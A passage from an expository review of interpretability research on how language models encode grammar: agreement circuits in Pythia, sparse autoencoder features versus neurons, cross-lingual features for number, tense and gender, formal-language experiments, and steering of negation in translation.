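The asymmetry is weak evidence because it could arise from how features combine. For sentences with a relative clause, Solinsky and Pakhomov list eight plural features in Pythia's embedding, and the effects of removing each one alone add up to 3.60. If the features contributed separately, the total could hardly be much more than 1. Perhaps the later layers treat a noun as plural only when several of these features are present, or perhaps the features' directions overlap so much that removing one takes away part of the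 others. In the first case, removing one feature would have a large effect and inserting one would have a small effect, whether or not the singular has a feature of its own.

The scarcity of singular features could also be partly an artifact of the SAEs. An SAE has to describe each activation with few features, and its offset doesn't count as one of them. If singular nouns are more common, the SAE can represent the singular with the offset and use a feature only for the plural, even if the model's own representation has no such asymmetry.

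The neurons of Pythia-1B are valuable evidence here because no SAE was involved. Yao and colleagues measured the ten neurons at the subject on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 verbs, adjectives and other words that are not nouns. The neurons' average activations ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 on plural nouns but were all about −0.1 on singular nouns, close to the values for words that are not nouns. These neurons therefore respond to a singular noun much as they do to a word with no number, as the privative account predicts.

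Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B seem to mark nouns only for the plural but to have separate features or neurons for each form of the verb. Among the eight late neurons in Pythia-1B, some are active only after plural subjects and others only after singular ones. One of the singular neurons averages 1.67 after a singular subject and −0.05 after a plural one, and it promotes "is", "was" and "has". In Pythia-70M, a singular-verb feature is active by default. Solinsky and Pakhomov point to similar asymmetries in studies of human brain activity, but they attribute the pattern to the language that people and models learn from, not to any likeness between the two.

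### How agreement emerges during training

Pythia models come with saved copies from many points in their training, so Yao and colleagues could follow the circuit as it developed. They studied Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random starting point. Up to step 512 of 143,000, every model favoured singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models chose the right verb for both sentences in a median of 96.9 percent of pairs, and Pythia-1B did so in 99.0 percent.

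The circuit kept changing long after that. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject it takes, starting from the highest-ranked, to reach at least 50 percent on both necessity and sufficiency. For Pythia-1B the estimates were:

| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

In eight of the ten smaller models, the number of neurons in the circuit fell from between 345 and 766 early in training to between 6 and 58 late in training. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, and their counts jumped back up at the same moments. Most of the neurons in the small late circuits were already in the larger early ones, so training mostly narrowed down an existing set instead of building a new one.

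The attention heads that carry number information from subject to verb also changed during training. Early on, two heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B carried nearly all of this information. From step 18,000 onwards, the fourteenth-layer head that appears in the final circuit carried most of it, and the neurons that had worked with the older heads gradually came to work with the new one. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller models.

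The later circuit is smaller and easier to describe than the early one, but it is no better at telling subjects from other nouns. Accuracy fell slightly, to 94.8 percent in Pythia-1B and a median of 91.7 percent in the smaller models, and the errors that remained at the end involved attractors. Yao and colleagues note a parallel with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a compact general solution. However, the accuracy results do not support the idea that the early circuit memorises cases and the later one applies a rule.

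Because of these changes, a description of a model at one point in training may not apply at another. The 18-neuron circuit was found in one model at the end of its training, and the same search at step 2,000 would have involved hundreds of neurons that each contributed a little. An SAE has the same limitation because it learns its dictionary from one saved copy of the model, and that dictionary may not fit an earlier copy.

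### Whether agreement needs sparse autoencoders

Controlling the verb does not require SAEs. Around 200 neurons do as well as SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, and 18 neurons and one attention head account for most of the effect in Pythia-1B. Yao and colleagues used labelled pairs to find a single dense direction in the head's 256-dimensional output. Swapping only the value along that direction had a sufficiency of 71 percent, compared with 68 percent for the whole head. Splitting the plural into eight SAE features looks inefficient by comparison.

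Some of that splitting may have no counterpart in the model. Solinsky and Pakhomov found pairs of features that behaved almost identically throughout their circuits, and suspect that the SAEs divided what should have been one feature. They also trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with its initial random weights. These SAEs reconstructed the untrained model's activations about as well as the other SAEs reconstructed the trained model's, so good reconstruction is not evidence that a dictionary has found anything meaningful.

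SAEs can find features that nobody was looking for, but the work on agreement made little use of this advantage. Researchers trained the dictionaries without labels, then used labelled singular and plural sentences to identify the number features, just as others did to identify neurons. The advantage would matter more for a concept that nobody can yet capture in minimal pairs.

The case for SAEs is stronger for understanding the individual parts. SAE work found the feature that stays active throughout a relative clause and explains why "The lawyers that the minister" leads to errors, and neither neuron study reports an equivalent. The neuron studies also don't show that their neurons are specific to number. Yao and colleagues tested the plural detectors on single words after "The", and a neuron that separates "guards" from "guard" there may also respond to something unrelated in ordinary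 text, as polysemantic neurons do. Settling this would require finding the number features and number neurons in the same model and comparing how both behave on ordinary text and on sentences with attractors.

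## Other grammatical categories and sentence structure

A list of English words is enough to explain the plural-noun features in Pythia-70M. Comparisons between languages make such a list harder to defend, because each language spells its grammatical categories in its own way. Researchers have compared number, tense, case and gender. Case shows a noun's role in the sentence, as in German "der Hund" for a dog that bites and "den Hund" for a dog that someone bites. Gender sorts nouns into classes that articles and adjectives have to match. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested number with sentence openings of this kind:

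| Language | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| English | The teacher sings | The teachers sing |
| French | Le voisin est | Les voisins sont |
| German | Der Lehrer ist | Die Lehrer sind |
| Turkish | Öğretmen hazır değil | Öğretmenler hazır değiller |

No single ending marks the plural in all four languages, and the German noun is the same in the singular and the plural. A feature that is active on every plural sentence and no singular one therefore cannot be detecting just one string.

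A feature that responds to plurals in several languages could still be lexical if it detects a family of strings, such as "-s", "-ler" and "sind". Each language therefore needs its own test cases in which form and category don't match. For example, the French verb "parler" ends in "-ler", like many Turkish plurals, but isn't plural. Gender is a particularly good test because it is partly arbitrary. The word for "table" is feminine in French and masculine in German, so a feature for feminine gender should respond to "la table" but not to "der Tisch", and a feature for female people should respond to neither.

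### Shared features in two multilingual models

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90 percent English, and in Aya-23-8B, whose training covered 23 languages. They took sentences in the same 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which annotators have labelled each word's grammatical properties. For every language and grammatical category, they trained a linear probe to detect the category in a sentence from the sum of the sentence's activation vectors in the model's middle layer. They also trained an SAE on that layer and used attribution patching to find the 32 SAE features that contributed most to each probe's answer.

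Overlap was measured as the number of features that the languages' sets share, divided by the number that appear in any of them. It reached 50 percent for some categories, which for two languages means that about 21 of the 32 features are the same. Random sets would almost never share a feature, since the dictionary has 32,768. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Overlap was greater for categories that many languages mark, such as number. It was similar in the two models, apart from a few categories such as negative polarity, so shared features do not seem to require a balanced mix of training languages.

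The average overlap between categories was only 13.9 percent, which suggests that the features shared across languages track grammar and not just sentence length. Longer sentences have larger summed activations and are more likely to contain a past-tense verb, a plural or almost anything else. A feature that tracks length could therefore help many probes in every language, but it would also create overlap between unrelated categories. Masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6 percent, which Brinkmann and colleagues attribute to words that express both at once, such as French "il".

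The SAE may exaggerate the sharing between languages. It learned its dictionary from 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so a direction that matters only for Polish case endings was unlikely to be included. The SAE would have to represent those endings with the nearest features it had learned from English, and the rest would go into the reconstruction error. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 93 percent of its predictive ability for English and French, but 81 percent for Chinese. Some language-specific grammar could be in the lost portion, which the overlap figures leave out.

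### What the probe results show

Brinkmann and colleagues then measured the probes' accuracy after ablating features. They called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual features in Llama reduced average accuracy to 61 percent, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of them reduced it to 64 percent. They concluded that a small group of widely shared features explains most of the probes' behaviour. However, they ranked the features partly by how strongly each one affected the probes, which gave that quarter an advantage.

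These ablations do not test whether the language model uses the features. The probe and the SAE work on the same layer, so none of the model's later layers is involved. If w is the probe's weight vector, dᵢ the feature's decoder direction and Fᵢ the feature's total activation over the sentence, then the feature's contribution to the probe's score, before the conversion to a probability, is

(w · dᵢ) × Fᵢ

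Ablating the feature subtracts this amount from the score. If w · dᵢ is 0.5 and Fᵢ is 6, the score falls by 3 whether or not the model uses the feature. The fall to 61 percent is therefore good evidence that the model stores these categories along directions common to the languages, but not that it relies on them when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the generated text.

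### Changing tense, gender and number in translations

To test effects on the model's output, Brinkmann and colleagues changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For tense, gender and number, they chose the multilingual feature whose activation pattern was easiest to interpret. At each step of generation, they set the feature at the last token to a multiple of its highest recorded value. They then ran the finished translation through the model without any intervention and used the probe to check whether, for instance, a present-tense sentence had become past. They used 64 examples for each setting.

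Changing a single feature was often enough to change the intended category, although for some categories it often failed. It rarely changed other categories. This is stronger evidence than the probe results, because the later layers had to turn the altered activation into words. The same change also had to produce different words in different languages, such as "was" in English and "war" in German. But the feature may not represent past tense as such, because a direction that promotes past-tense verbs in all four languages at once would have the same effect if the rest of the context ruled out the wrong languages. The feature in Pythia-70M that promotes both "sont" and "são" may work like this.

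The test sentences for gender were about people, such as Sam or Sarah in English and Lukas or Hannah in German, and the model had to choose between "he" and "she" or their equivalents. A feature for whether a person is male or female would be enough to do this, so the result doesn't show that the feature represents the grammatical gender of nouns such as "table".

The interventions also had drawbacks. Brinkmann and colleagues often had to set the feature to values far above any that occur in ordinary text, and they had to tune these values separately for each category and language. When they tried the method on more natural sentences, it sometimes had no effect and sometimes produced nonsense, such as endless repetition of one token. They also cite evidence that dense directions steer models better than SAE features do.

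### Recurring features without the expected effect

Their experiment on translation involved only a handful of features, so the evidence for most of the shared features is only that they recur across languages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested how strong this kind of evidence is. They studied translation rather than grammar. They used a method from earlier work to find features in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B that were supposed to make the model start translating a text instead of summarising it or commenting on it.

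The method finds features that are strongly and regularly active at certain points in a translation request, then keeps those whose ablation shifts the model's internal state in a consistent direction. Nguyen and colleagues ran it in four settings: English to Chinese with an English instruction, Chinese to English with a Chinese instruction, and Chinese to Japanese with an instruction in either English or Chinese. The number of features that passed in all four settings was, by coincidence, 22 in each model.

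They then doubled or ablated each feature on 862 new examples and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. A translation switch should raise the score when doubled and lower it when ablated. In Gemma 2, only one feature did so in all four settings. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and ablating it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. In Gemma 3, they also single out one feature, but six others changed the score in the expected direction in every setting, only more weakly. Another feature lowered the score by 10 to 20 points when ablated but also lowered it when doubled, so the model seems to depend on it for something other than a decision to translate.

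According to Nguyen and colleagues, the features that failed lacked the expected effect even in the settings where the method had found them, so the problem was not a failure to transfer between languages. The two successful features transferred very well. The tests covered 23 combinations of languages, including Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese, which had played no part in the search. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature improved the translations in every combination. Doubling the Gemma 3 feature did so in all but one, although some of the gains were too small to be statistically significant.

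This counts against reading the overlap figures from Llama and Aya as counts of features that affect the model's output. Brinkmann and colleagues selected features by their influence on a probe, which is a stricter requirement than regular activity but still doesn't show that the features influence the output. The results for the two successful features support their other claim, that a feature can have the same effect in many languages. Nguyen and colleagues intervened on one feature at a time, so the unsuccessful features might still have an effect as a group.

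### A survey of 145 phenomena

Jing and colleagues studied far more phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, all drawn from linguistics textbooks. These range from suffixes and passives to metaphor and politeness. For each one, they wrote five sentence pairs by hand, used a language model to expand the set to 50, and corrected the results. They ran the pairs through Llama-3.1-8B, which has an SAE for each of its 32 layers, and ranked the features by FRC, the score that combines sufficiency and necessity. They then used GPT-4o to classify, from activation patterns, which of the ten top-ranked features matched the phenomenon. Linguists agreed with GPT-4o's classification on 279 of 290 sampled features. In ten of the other eleven cases, GPT-4o had classified a feature as a match and the linguists rejected it.

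The average FRC of the selected features was fairly high at every level of language:

| Level | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology (the forms of words) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax (the arrangement of words) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Semantics (meaning) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics (use in context) | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Some of this success comes from choosing and scoring the features on the same 50 pairs. In a very large dictionary, some features will do well on 50 pairs by luck.

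The sentence pairs are a bigger problem. Their instructions called for an edit that removes the phenomenon, changes as little else as possible and leaves a grammatical sentence. The examples they give show what this meant in practice:

| Phenomenon | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Verb-forming suffix | He was able to stabilize the situation. | He was able to stable the situation. |
| "Be" as a linking verb | My grandmother was a nurse. | My grandmother worked as a nurse. |
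| Reference to something known | That customer complained about service. | A customer complained about service. |
| Plural noun | I like these books | I like these book |

Every edit removes the marker itself (the suffix, the form of "be", the word "that" or the plural "-s"). A feature that detects only the marker would get a perfect score on pairs like these, as in the invented example with "because". Two of the edited sentences are also ungrammatical, which allows further explanations for a change in activation. For example, a feature for infinitives would turn off when "stable" replaces "stabilize", even if the feature has nothing to do with suffixes.

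Jing and colleagues' past-tense feature was active on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of 320 control sentences with the suffixes "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". It is therefore not a general suffix detector, but it could still be detecting "-ed". Sentences with "naked" and "hundred" would test that, as would irregular past forms such as "went". Their feature for intransitive verbs, which take no object, was active on 74 of 80 examples and on none of 320 control sentences with other kinds of verb. This feature could be responding to particular verbs rather than to the missing object. Comparing "She ate" with "She ate lunch" would be a better test, because the verb stays the same and only the structure changes.

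### High scores and weak interventions

If these features controlled the phenomena they match, changing them should visibly change the model's writing. Jing and colleagues set single features to 10 or to 0 during generation and found that people could not easily see a difference. They therefore asked GPT-4o to compare the texts. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the phenomenon became more prominent with the feature at 10, or less prominent with it at 0, next to the figure for randomly chosen features:

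| Feature | Set to 10 (feature / random) | Set to 0 (feature / random) |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 / 4 | 48 / 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 / 24 | 48 / 40 |
| Simile | 72 / 52 | 48 / 52 |
| Politeness | 60 / 32 | 44 / 20 |

Only politeness clearly differs from the random features in both directions. For past tense, the gap under ablation is four percentage points, or two texts in 50. A causality feature did only slightly better.

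Setting a feature to 10 is also a drastic change. The past-tense feature is in layer 8, where the selected English morphology features peak at an average of only 0.35, so 10 is nearly 30 times as high. One text produced this way had more past-tense verbs, but it was barely coherent.

Jing and colleagues suggest that several features share control of each phenomenon, so the others compensate when one is missing. They tested this for simile and politeness by changing up to four features at once in the same layer. Changing more features hardly increased the effect relative to changing the same number of random features. Other layers could still be compensating.

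Differences in measurement may explain part of the gap. Studies of agreement measure the probability of a single verb, so they can detect small shifts. GPT-4o compared texts of up to 100 tokens, most of which had little to do with the feature. A past-tense feature could considerably affect the choice between "walk" and "walked" without making the past tense noticeably more prominent overall.

### Grammar by layer and by language

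Jing and colleagues also propose that the model handles language in four stages. To find them, they recorded which of their features were most active in each layer on 50 English sentences:

| Layers | Main phenomena | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Word forms and basic syntax | past tense, plural nouns, passive voice |
| 3–8 | Complex syntax | relative clauses, cleft sentences, ellipsis |
| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics | tag questions, discourse markers, politeness |
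| 17–31 | Deeper meaning and rhetoric | personification, metaphor, topic and comment |

The stages overlap a good deal. Metaphor appears in the second and fourth, and politeness in the third and fourth. The first stage also includes verbs such as "know", which imply that what follows is true, and expressions that refer back to something, such as pronouns. A model is unlikely to work out within its first three layers what a pronoun refers to, but a feature that recognises pronouns from a list would be active there and would score well on pairs that remove the pronoun. Phenomena with an obvious marker may therefore come first only because the marker is visible in the input.

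They also compared 24 phenomena that English and Chinese have in common. The two languages shared fewer features for morphology and syntax than for semantics and pragmatics. This seems to conflict with the extensive sharing of grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found, but only two of the 24 phenomena were morphological, and Chinese has little inflection to compare. Pairs that remove a marker also favour features for that marker, which the other language usually lacks. Overlap would also be low if many of the selected features were lexical.

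### Features in languages with known rules

In natural language, nobody knows exactly which features a model ought to have. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided this problem by training small two-layer models on three artificial languages whose rules they wrote. Dyck-2 contains correctly matched brackets of two types. Expr contains arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments. The third is a tiny version of English with ten words for each of six parts of speech and no inflection, agreement or relative clauses. Over 99 percent of each model's output followed the rules.

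To write valid Expr sequences, a model must track how many expressions are still missing. Take the invented sequence "add 3 negate 5". The count starts at 1. It rises to 2 after "add", which needs two arguments, and falls to 1 after "3". It stays at 1 after "negate", which supplies one expression but needs another, and reaches 0 after "5". Menon and colleagues found a feature that is active when the count is 1, with a correlation of 0.97. In the English model, they found features for adjectives, adverbs, verbs and conjunctions, with correlations from 0.93 to almost 1.

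By the definitions used here, the adjective feature is lexical, because adjectives in this language are a list of ten words. The Expr feature is abstract, because any number of expressions can still be missing after the digit "3", so no list of tokens could explain when the feature is active.

Neither feature had the effect that its correlation suggests. In the tiny English, only a noun can follow an adjective, so strengthening the adjective feature, which had a correlation of 0.98 with its grammatical category, should have produced more nouns. Menon and colleagues fixed the feature at 11 values from its maximum to the negative of that maximum, but the mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences stayed about the same. When they gave the Expr model unfinished sequences that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions, it supplied the correct number whatever the value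 of its feature. Other features may have carried the same information, especially in the English model, where features for individual words would be enough to identify an adjective.

The type of SAE also made a large difference. When Menon and colleagues replaced the English model's activations with reconstructions from SAEs that did not normalise their inputs, 92 percent of the model's sentences were still valid with TopK SAEs, compared with 0.3 percent with SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

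Menon and colleagues tried to obtain features with real effects by adding a term to the SAE's loss. It takes the feature activations l₁ and l₂ of two similar tokens in the same sentence and mixes them in a random proportion λ. If g is the rest of the computation, from the SAE's decoder to the logits, the new term is the mean squared difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

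The term is small if moving halfway from one token's features to the other's also moves the output halfway. SAEs trained this way had features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that worked as expected. Strengthening the adjective features, for example, produced more nouns, but the sentences quickly became ungrammatical.

The new term produced no such features for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. Menon and colleagues plausibly attribute this to how much the next word depends on context. In their version of English, an adjective, verb or adverb can be followed by the same kinds of word wherever it appears, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object. The model can only determine this from earlier words, through attention. The new term favours features whose effect on the output is nearly linear, and attention is far from linear. For Dyck-2 and Expr, which require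 counting across the whole sequence, the new SAEs yielded no interpretable features.

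## Negation

In three language models, changing a single feature for negation makes most affirmative sentences negative, or most negative sentences affirmative, when the model translates them. This effect is far larger than the one Jing and colleagues got by changing single features for past tense or simile, which was hard to see in the model's writing. But the negation result doesn't establish whether the feature represents negation or only the word "not".

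### Marker, scope and meaning

Negation reverses the truth value of a proposition. "She is not happy" is true exactly when "she is happy" is false. The word that signals the reversal, such as "not", is called the marker. The marker's scope is the part of the sentence whose truth value it reverses, according to *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024). In "She is not happy, but she is staying", the scope covers the claim that she is happy but not the claim that she is staying.

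A feature could track the marker, the words in its scope, or the reversed meaning, whatever wording produces it. Five expressions help to tell these apart:

| Expression | Marker "not" | Words in the scope of "not" | Reversed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| not happy | on | on | on |
| unhappy | off | off | on |
| failed to arrive | off | off | on |
| rarely | off | off | partly on |
| not impossible | on | on | off |

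Some negative expressions reverse a meaning only approximately. A person in a neutral mood is neither happy nor unhappy, so "unhappy" is stronger than "not happy". For the same reason, "she is not unhappy" does not mean "she is happy", as *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) points out. "Failed to arrive" means that someone did not arrive, and usually that they tried or that others expected them. "She rarely calls" denies that she calls often but implies that she sometimes does. In "not impossible", the two negative elements cancel out, because a plan that is not impossible is possible.

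The last case also affects where to measure activations. At "not", the model has not yet processed "impossible", so even a perfect feature for reversed meaning might be active there. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the sentence, which works well for causality, would count that feature as active. A fair comparison uses activations after "impossible".

A label seldom shows which of the three a feature tracks. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists one from the residual stream of GPT-2 small that GPT-3.5 labelled "phrases indicating negation or contradiction". The tokens whose logits the feature raises most include "necessarily", "exactly", "entirely", "uncommon" and "withstanding", all of which commonly follow "not". "Notwithstanding" means "despite" and negates nothing, while "not uncommon" is affirmative in meaning. The list therefore fits the label no better than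 it fits a feature that is active at "not" and helps predict the next token, and nothing in the list suggests contradiction.

The feature is active on 0.146 percent of tokens. "Not" is more common than that in most English prose, so the feature may respond to only some uses of the word, such as the hedges "not necessarily" and "not exactly". The label could describe a feature for the word "not", for a few stock phrases, or for negation in general. Testing the feature on "unhappy" and "failed to arrive" would rule out at least one of these possibilities.

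### Finding one feature per model

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of SAE features for negation. Three of its four authors also worked on the study of translation features in Gemma described above, which found that most recurring features lacked the expected effect.

GPT-5.4-mini generated 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store". The pairs use only one negation marker per language ("not", "ne … pas", "không" or "bù"). Every English sentence contains a form of "be" or a verb such as "can" or "will", so that the two sentences in a pair differ only by "not". With other verbs, the negative would also need "do", as in "she does not sing". In each language, 150 pairs were used to compute dense directions, 100 to tune the method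 and 100 for the final test. No predicate (the verb or adjective that the marker negates) appears in more than one of these groups. The search for SAE features used only the English pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues ranked the features by the difference

δ = mean activation in negative sentences − mean activation in affirmative sentences

at the first token of the predicate, for example "finish" in "We will not finish the chapter tonight". If a feature averages 2.5 there after "not" and 0.1 in the affirmative versions, δ is 2.4.

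To avoid testing every feature, they first steered with the ten highest-ranked features together, one layer at a time. This worked in only three layers of Gemma-3-4B, five of Qwen3.5-9B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the ten features from each of those layers individually, and only a small fraction had a strong effect. For the final test, they took the feature that worked best on English sentences in each model and tested it in all four languages, without further selection.

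In that test, the model received a sentence to translate, and Nguyen and colleagues either added the feature's decoder direction to the activations at every token of the sentence or subtracted it. They did not modify the activations at the tokens of the instruction or the model's output. The vector they added or subtracted was four times as long as the average difference between the activations for negative and affirmative sentences.

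### Results on translated sentences

A translation counted as a successful flip only if it had the opposite polarity (negative instead of affirmative, or the reverse), was in the requested language, and was free of degenerate repetition. Its wording also had to stay close enough to the model's normal translation of the opposite sentence to preserve the rest of the content. Nguyen and colleagues excluded any sentence whose polarity the model's normal translation had failed to preserve. For Gemma, this left 97 of the 100 negative Chinese sentences, and steering removed the negation from 92 of them (94.8 percent).

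The table gives the percentage of successful flips in the final test, first for adding negation and then for removing it:

| Language of the sentence | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0 / 91.0 | 97.0 / 95.0 | 83.8 / 91.0 |
| Vietnamese | 91.0 / 95.9 | 93.0 / 93.9 | 72.0 / 57.1 |
| French | 97.0 / 95.0 | 99.0 / 97.0 | 87.0 / 92.0 |
| Chinese | 95.0 / 94.8 | 96.0 / 97.8 | 90.0 / 82.3 |

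Gemma's features worked at least 91 percent of the time, and Qwen's at least 93 percent. Llama's worked between 57 and 92 percent of the time and did worst in Vietnamese.

The same features also worked on sentences in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. Success rates were 87 to 99 percent for Gemma, 92 to 99 percent for Qwen and 77 to 95 percent for Llama.

To test more natural text, Nguyen and colleagues took sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated texts, and had a language model write a version of each with the opposite polarity. One of the resulting sentences is "Schneider did not testify via videolink from a USAF base in his homeland." After checks in all four languages, 216 items remained. Removing negation from the main clause succeeded at least 91.6 percent of the time in every model and language. Adding negation succeeded 91.5 to 97.2 percent of the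 time in Gemma, but in Llama it succeeded only 67.9 percent of the time for French sentences and 62.9 percent for Chinese ones.

These last figures may be slightly too high. A language model judged the flips on the natural sentences. When people checked 1,728 of Gemma's steered translations, they rejected 106 flips that the judge had accepted and accepted only three that it had rejected. On the short sentences, simple rules replaced the judge and agreed with the human checkers 96.5 percent of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were flips that the rules had missed.

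The models translated the English sentences into Vietnamese and the sentences in the other seven languages into English. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one direction affects how the models process negation in eight languages, but much weaker evidence that the same direction affects how they produce it in all eight.

### What the three features respond to

Nguyen and colleagues also recorded where each feature was active in the group of 150 pairs from each language. The table shows some of the most frequent tokens, with the number of activations in negative sentences first and in affirmative sentences second:

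| Feature | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 4 | "not" 132 / 0; "cannot" 18 / 0 | "pas" 150 / 0; "ne" 118 / 0 | "không" 150 / 0; "tôi" (I) 29 / 29 | "bù" 78 / 0; "hěn" (very) 3 / 41 |
| Qwen, layer 10 | "not" 132 / 0; full stop 107 / 0 | "pas" 150 / 0; full stop 125 / 0 | "không" 150 / 0; full stop 11 / 0 | "bù" 37 / 0; full stop 18 / 0 |
| Llama, layer 13 | full stop 83 / 0; "the" 19 / 0 | "pas" 69 / 0; full stop 31 / 0 | "thích" (like) 3 / 0 | "xǐhuan" (like) 18 / 0; full stop 12 / 0 |

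The feature in Gemma mainly detects negation markers, such as "not", "pas", "không" and "bù". These words have no spelling in common, so the feature responds to more than a string of letters. But a short list of markers explains most of its activity, so it is lexical, like a feature for "because", "weil" and "parce que". In affirmative sentences, it activates most often on "tôi" and "hěn". In Chinese, "hěn" often comes before an adjective in an affirmative sentence, where "bù" would come in a negative one, so the feature may partly respond to that position.

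Frequency counts like these exaggerate how closely a feature follows the marker. "Not" appears in almost every negative sentence, while the predicates vary, so no single predicate can reach a high count. Gemma's feature ranked among the top ten in its layer by activation at the predicate, so it is probably somewhat active there too.

Llama's feature is mostly active on words other than the negation markers in negated sentences, and Qwen's is active on both the markers and other words. Qwen's feature is active at 107 full stops in the English negative sentences and at none in the affirmative ones. Since the full stop itself is the same in both, the model must have carried information about the negation forward from earlier tokens, as Pythia-70M does with the grammatical number of the main subject.

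That information could be that the sentence contains a negation marker, that the full stop closes a negated clause, or that the whole sentence is a denial. Single-clause sentences can't distinguish these possibilities, because everything after "not" is normally within its scope. A sentence such as "He is not here, but she is" would help, because a feature for scope should turn off at "she is", while a feature for an earlier negation marker should stay on.

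### How a marker detector can control polarity

A feature that mainly detects the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a translation because that word is normally what makes the sentence negative, so a correct translation must depend on it. Adding Gemma's feature in the fourth layer gives the later layers roughly the signal they would receive if the sentence contained "not", and the model translates the sentence as if it did. The plural-noun features in Pythia-70M are also lexical and affect the verb.

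Recognizing the negation marker is also often enough for translation. A model can turn "not impossible" into French "pas impossible" by translating the two negative elements separately, without working out that the thing is possible. A feature for the reversed meaning would be more useful for answering a question such as "The plan is not impossible. Can it be done?", but Nguyen and colleagues tested only translation.

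Their method of removing negation also differs from ablation because they subtracted a fixed vector at every token, even where the feature was already at zero. In Vietnamese, Llama's feature was rarely active, yet subtracting its direction still removed the negation in 57.1 percent of cases. This shows that the direction can influence polarity, but not that the model relies on the feature when it reads an ordinary sentence. Ablation would test that more directly, because it removes only the feature's actual activation.

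These experiments cover only one of the five expressions in the table at the start, "not happy". Nguyen and colleagues restricted their search to verbal negation with an explicit marker and left prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "fail" to future work. They also interpreted only one feature per model, the one that steered best. Any of the three models could contain a feature that responds to "unhappy" and "failed to arrive" as well as to "not". The experiments could have missed it, because a search based on "not" does not favor features that also cover other forms.

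### Dense directions and translations without "not"

Nguyen and colleagues tested dense directions as well as SAE features, using six models. Each dense direction is the average difference in activations between negative and affirmative sentences. Steering with a direction from the same language added negation in 60 to 99 percent of cases and removed it in 75 to 100 percent. Directions from different languages were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction computed from English sentences also worked in the other three languages, though its lowest success rate at adding negation was 48 percent. Random directions of the same length typically added no negation and removed it in at most 8 percent of cases, so the size of the change to the activations alone does not explain these results.

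In Gemma and Qwen, the single SAE features did as well as the dense directions, and sometimes better. On the natural Chinese sentences, Qwen's feature added negation in 95.3 percent of cases, and the dense direction from English did so in 84.2 percent. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer separately for each method, so the comparison is not exact.

Only the dense directions gave a result that seems to go beyond explicit markers. The models sometimes translated a negative Chinese sentence without using "not", for example with "unwilling", "dissatisfied" or "rarely". Nguyen and colleagues found 44 such translations across the six models. Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them, turning "unwilling to participate" into "want to participate" and "rarely order takeout" into "often order takeout". It succeeded in 11 of 22 cases for the two Qwen models and 19 of 22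 for the other four.

In the examples that Nguyen and colleagues give, they applied the intervention to a Chinese sentence containing the ordinary marker "bù". Removing the signal for "bù" led the model to choose a different adjective or adverb, so the direction does more than delete the word "not" from the English output. The examples do not show that the direction also covers words such as "unwilling" in the input. Testing whether it represents lexical negation would require subtracting it from a sentence that contains "unwilling". That test is missing, as is the same experiment with an SAE feature.

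Nguyen and colleagues also trained linear probes, which separated negative from affirmative sentences perfectly in the middle layers. The probes worked across a much wider range of layers than steering did, so in many layers negation is easy to detect but steering it has little effect.

### Negative polarity in the survey of shared features

Negative polarity was one of the few categories for which Brinkmann and colleagues found different amounts of sharing between languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Nguyen and colleagues interpret those results as showing weak sharing, which seems to conflict with their own finding that a single feature controls negation in eight languages.

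Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Brinkmann and colleagues counted how many of the top 32 features the languages have in common. If two languages share one of those features, their sets together contain 63 different features, and the overlap is 1/63, or 1.6 percent. A single feature that works in every language would therefore add little to the overlap. Nguyen and colleagues looked for one such feature and did not measure what proportion of the other features the languages share.

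The choice of sentences also matters. The two sentences in a minimal pair are nearly identical except for the negation marker, so comparing their activations makes a negation feature easy to spot. Brinkmann and colleagues used natural sentences and summed the activations over all tokens. A feature that is active only at "not" then contributes one token's activation to the sum, while features for other properties may contribute dozens. The probe is therefore more likely to rely on whatever else tends to accompany negation in that language's texts.

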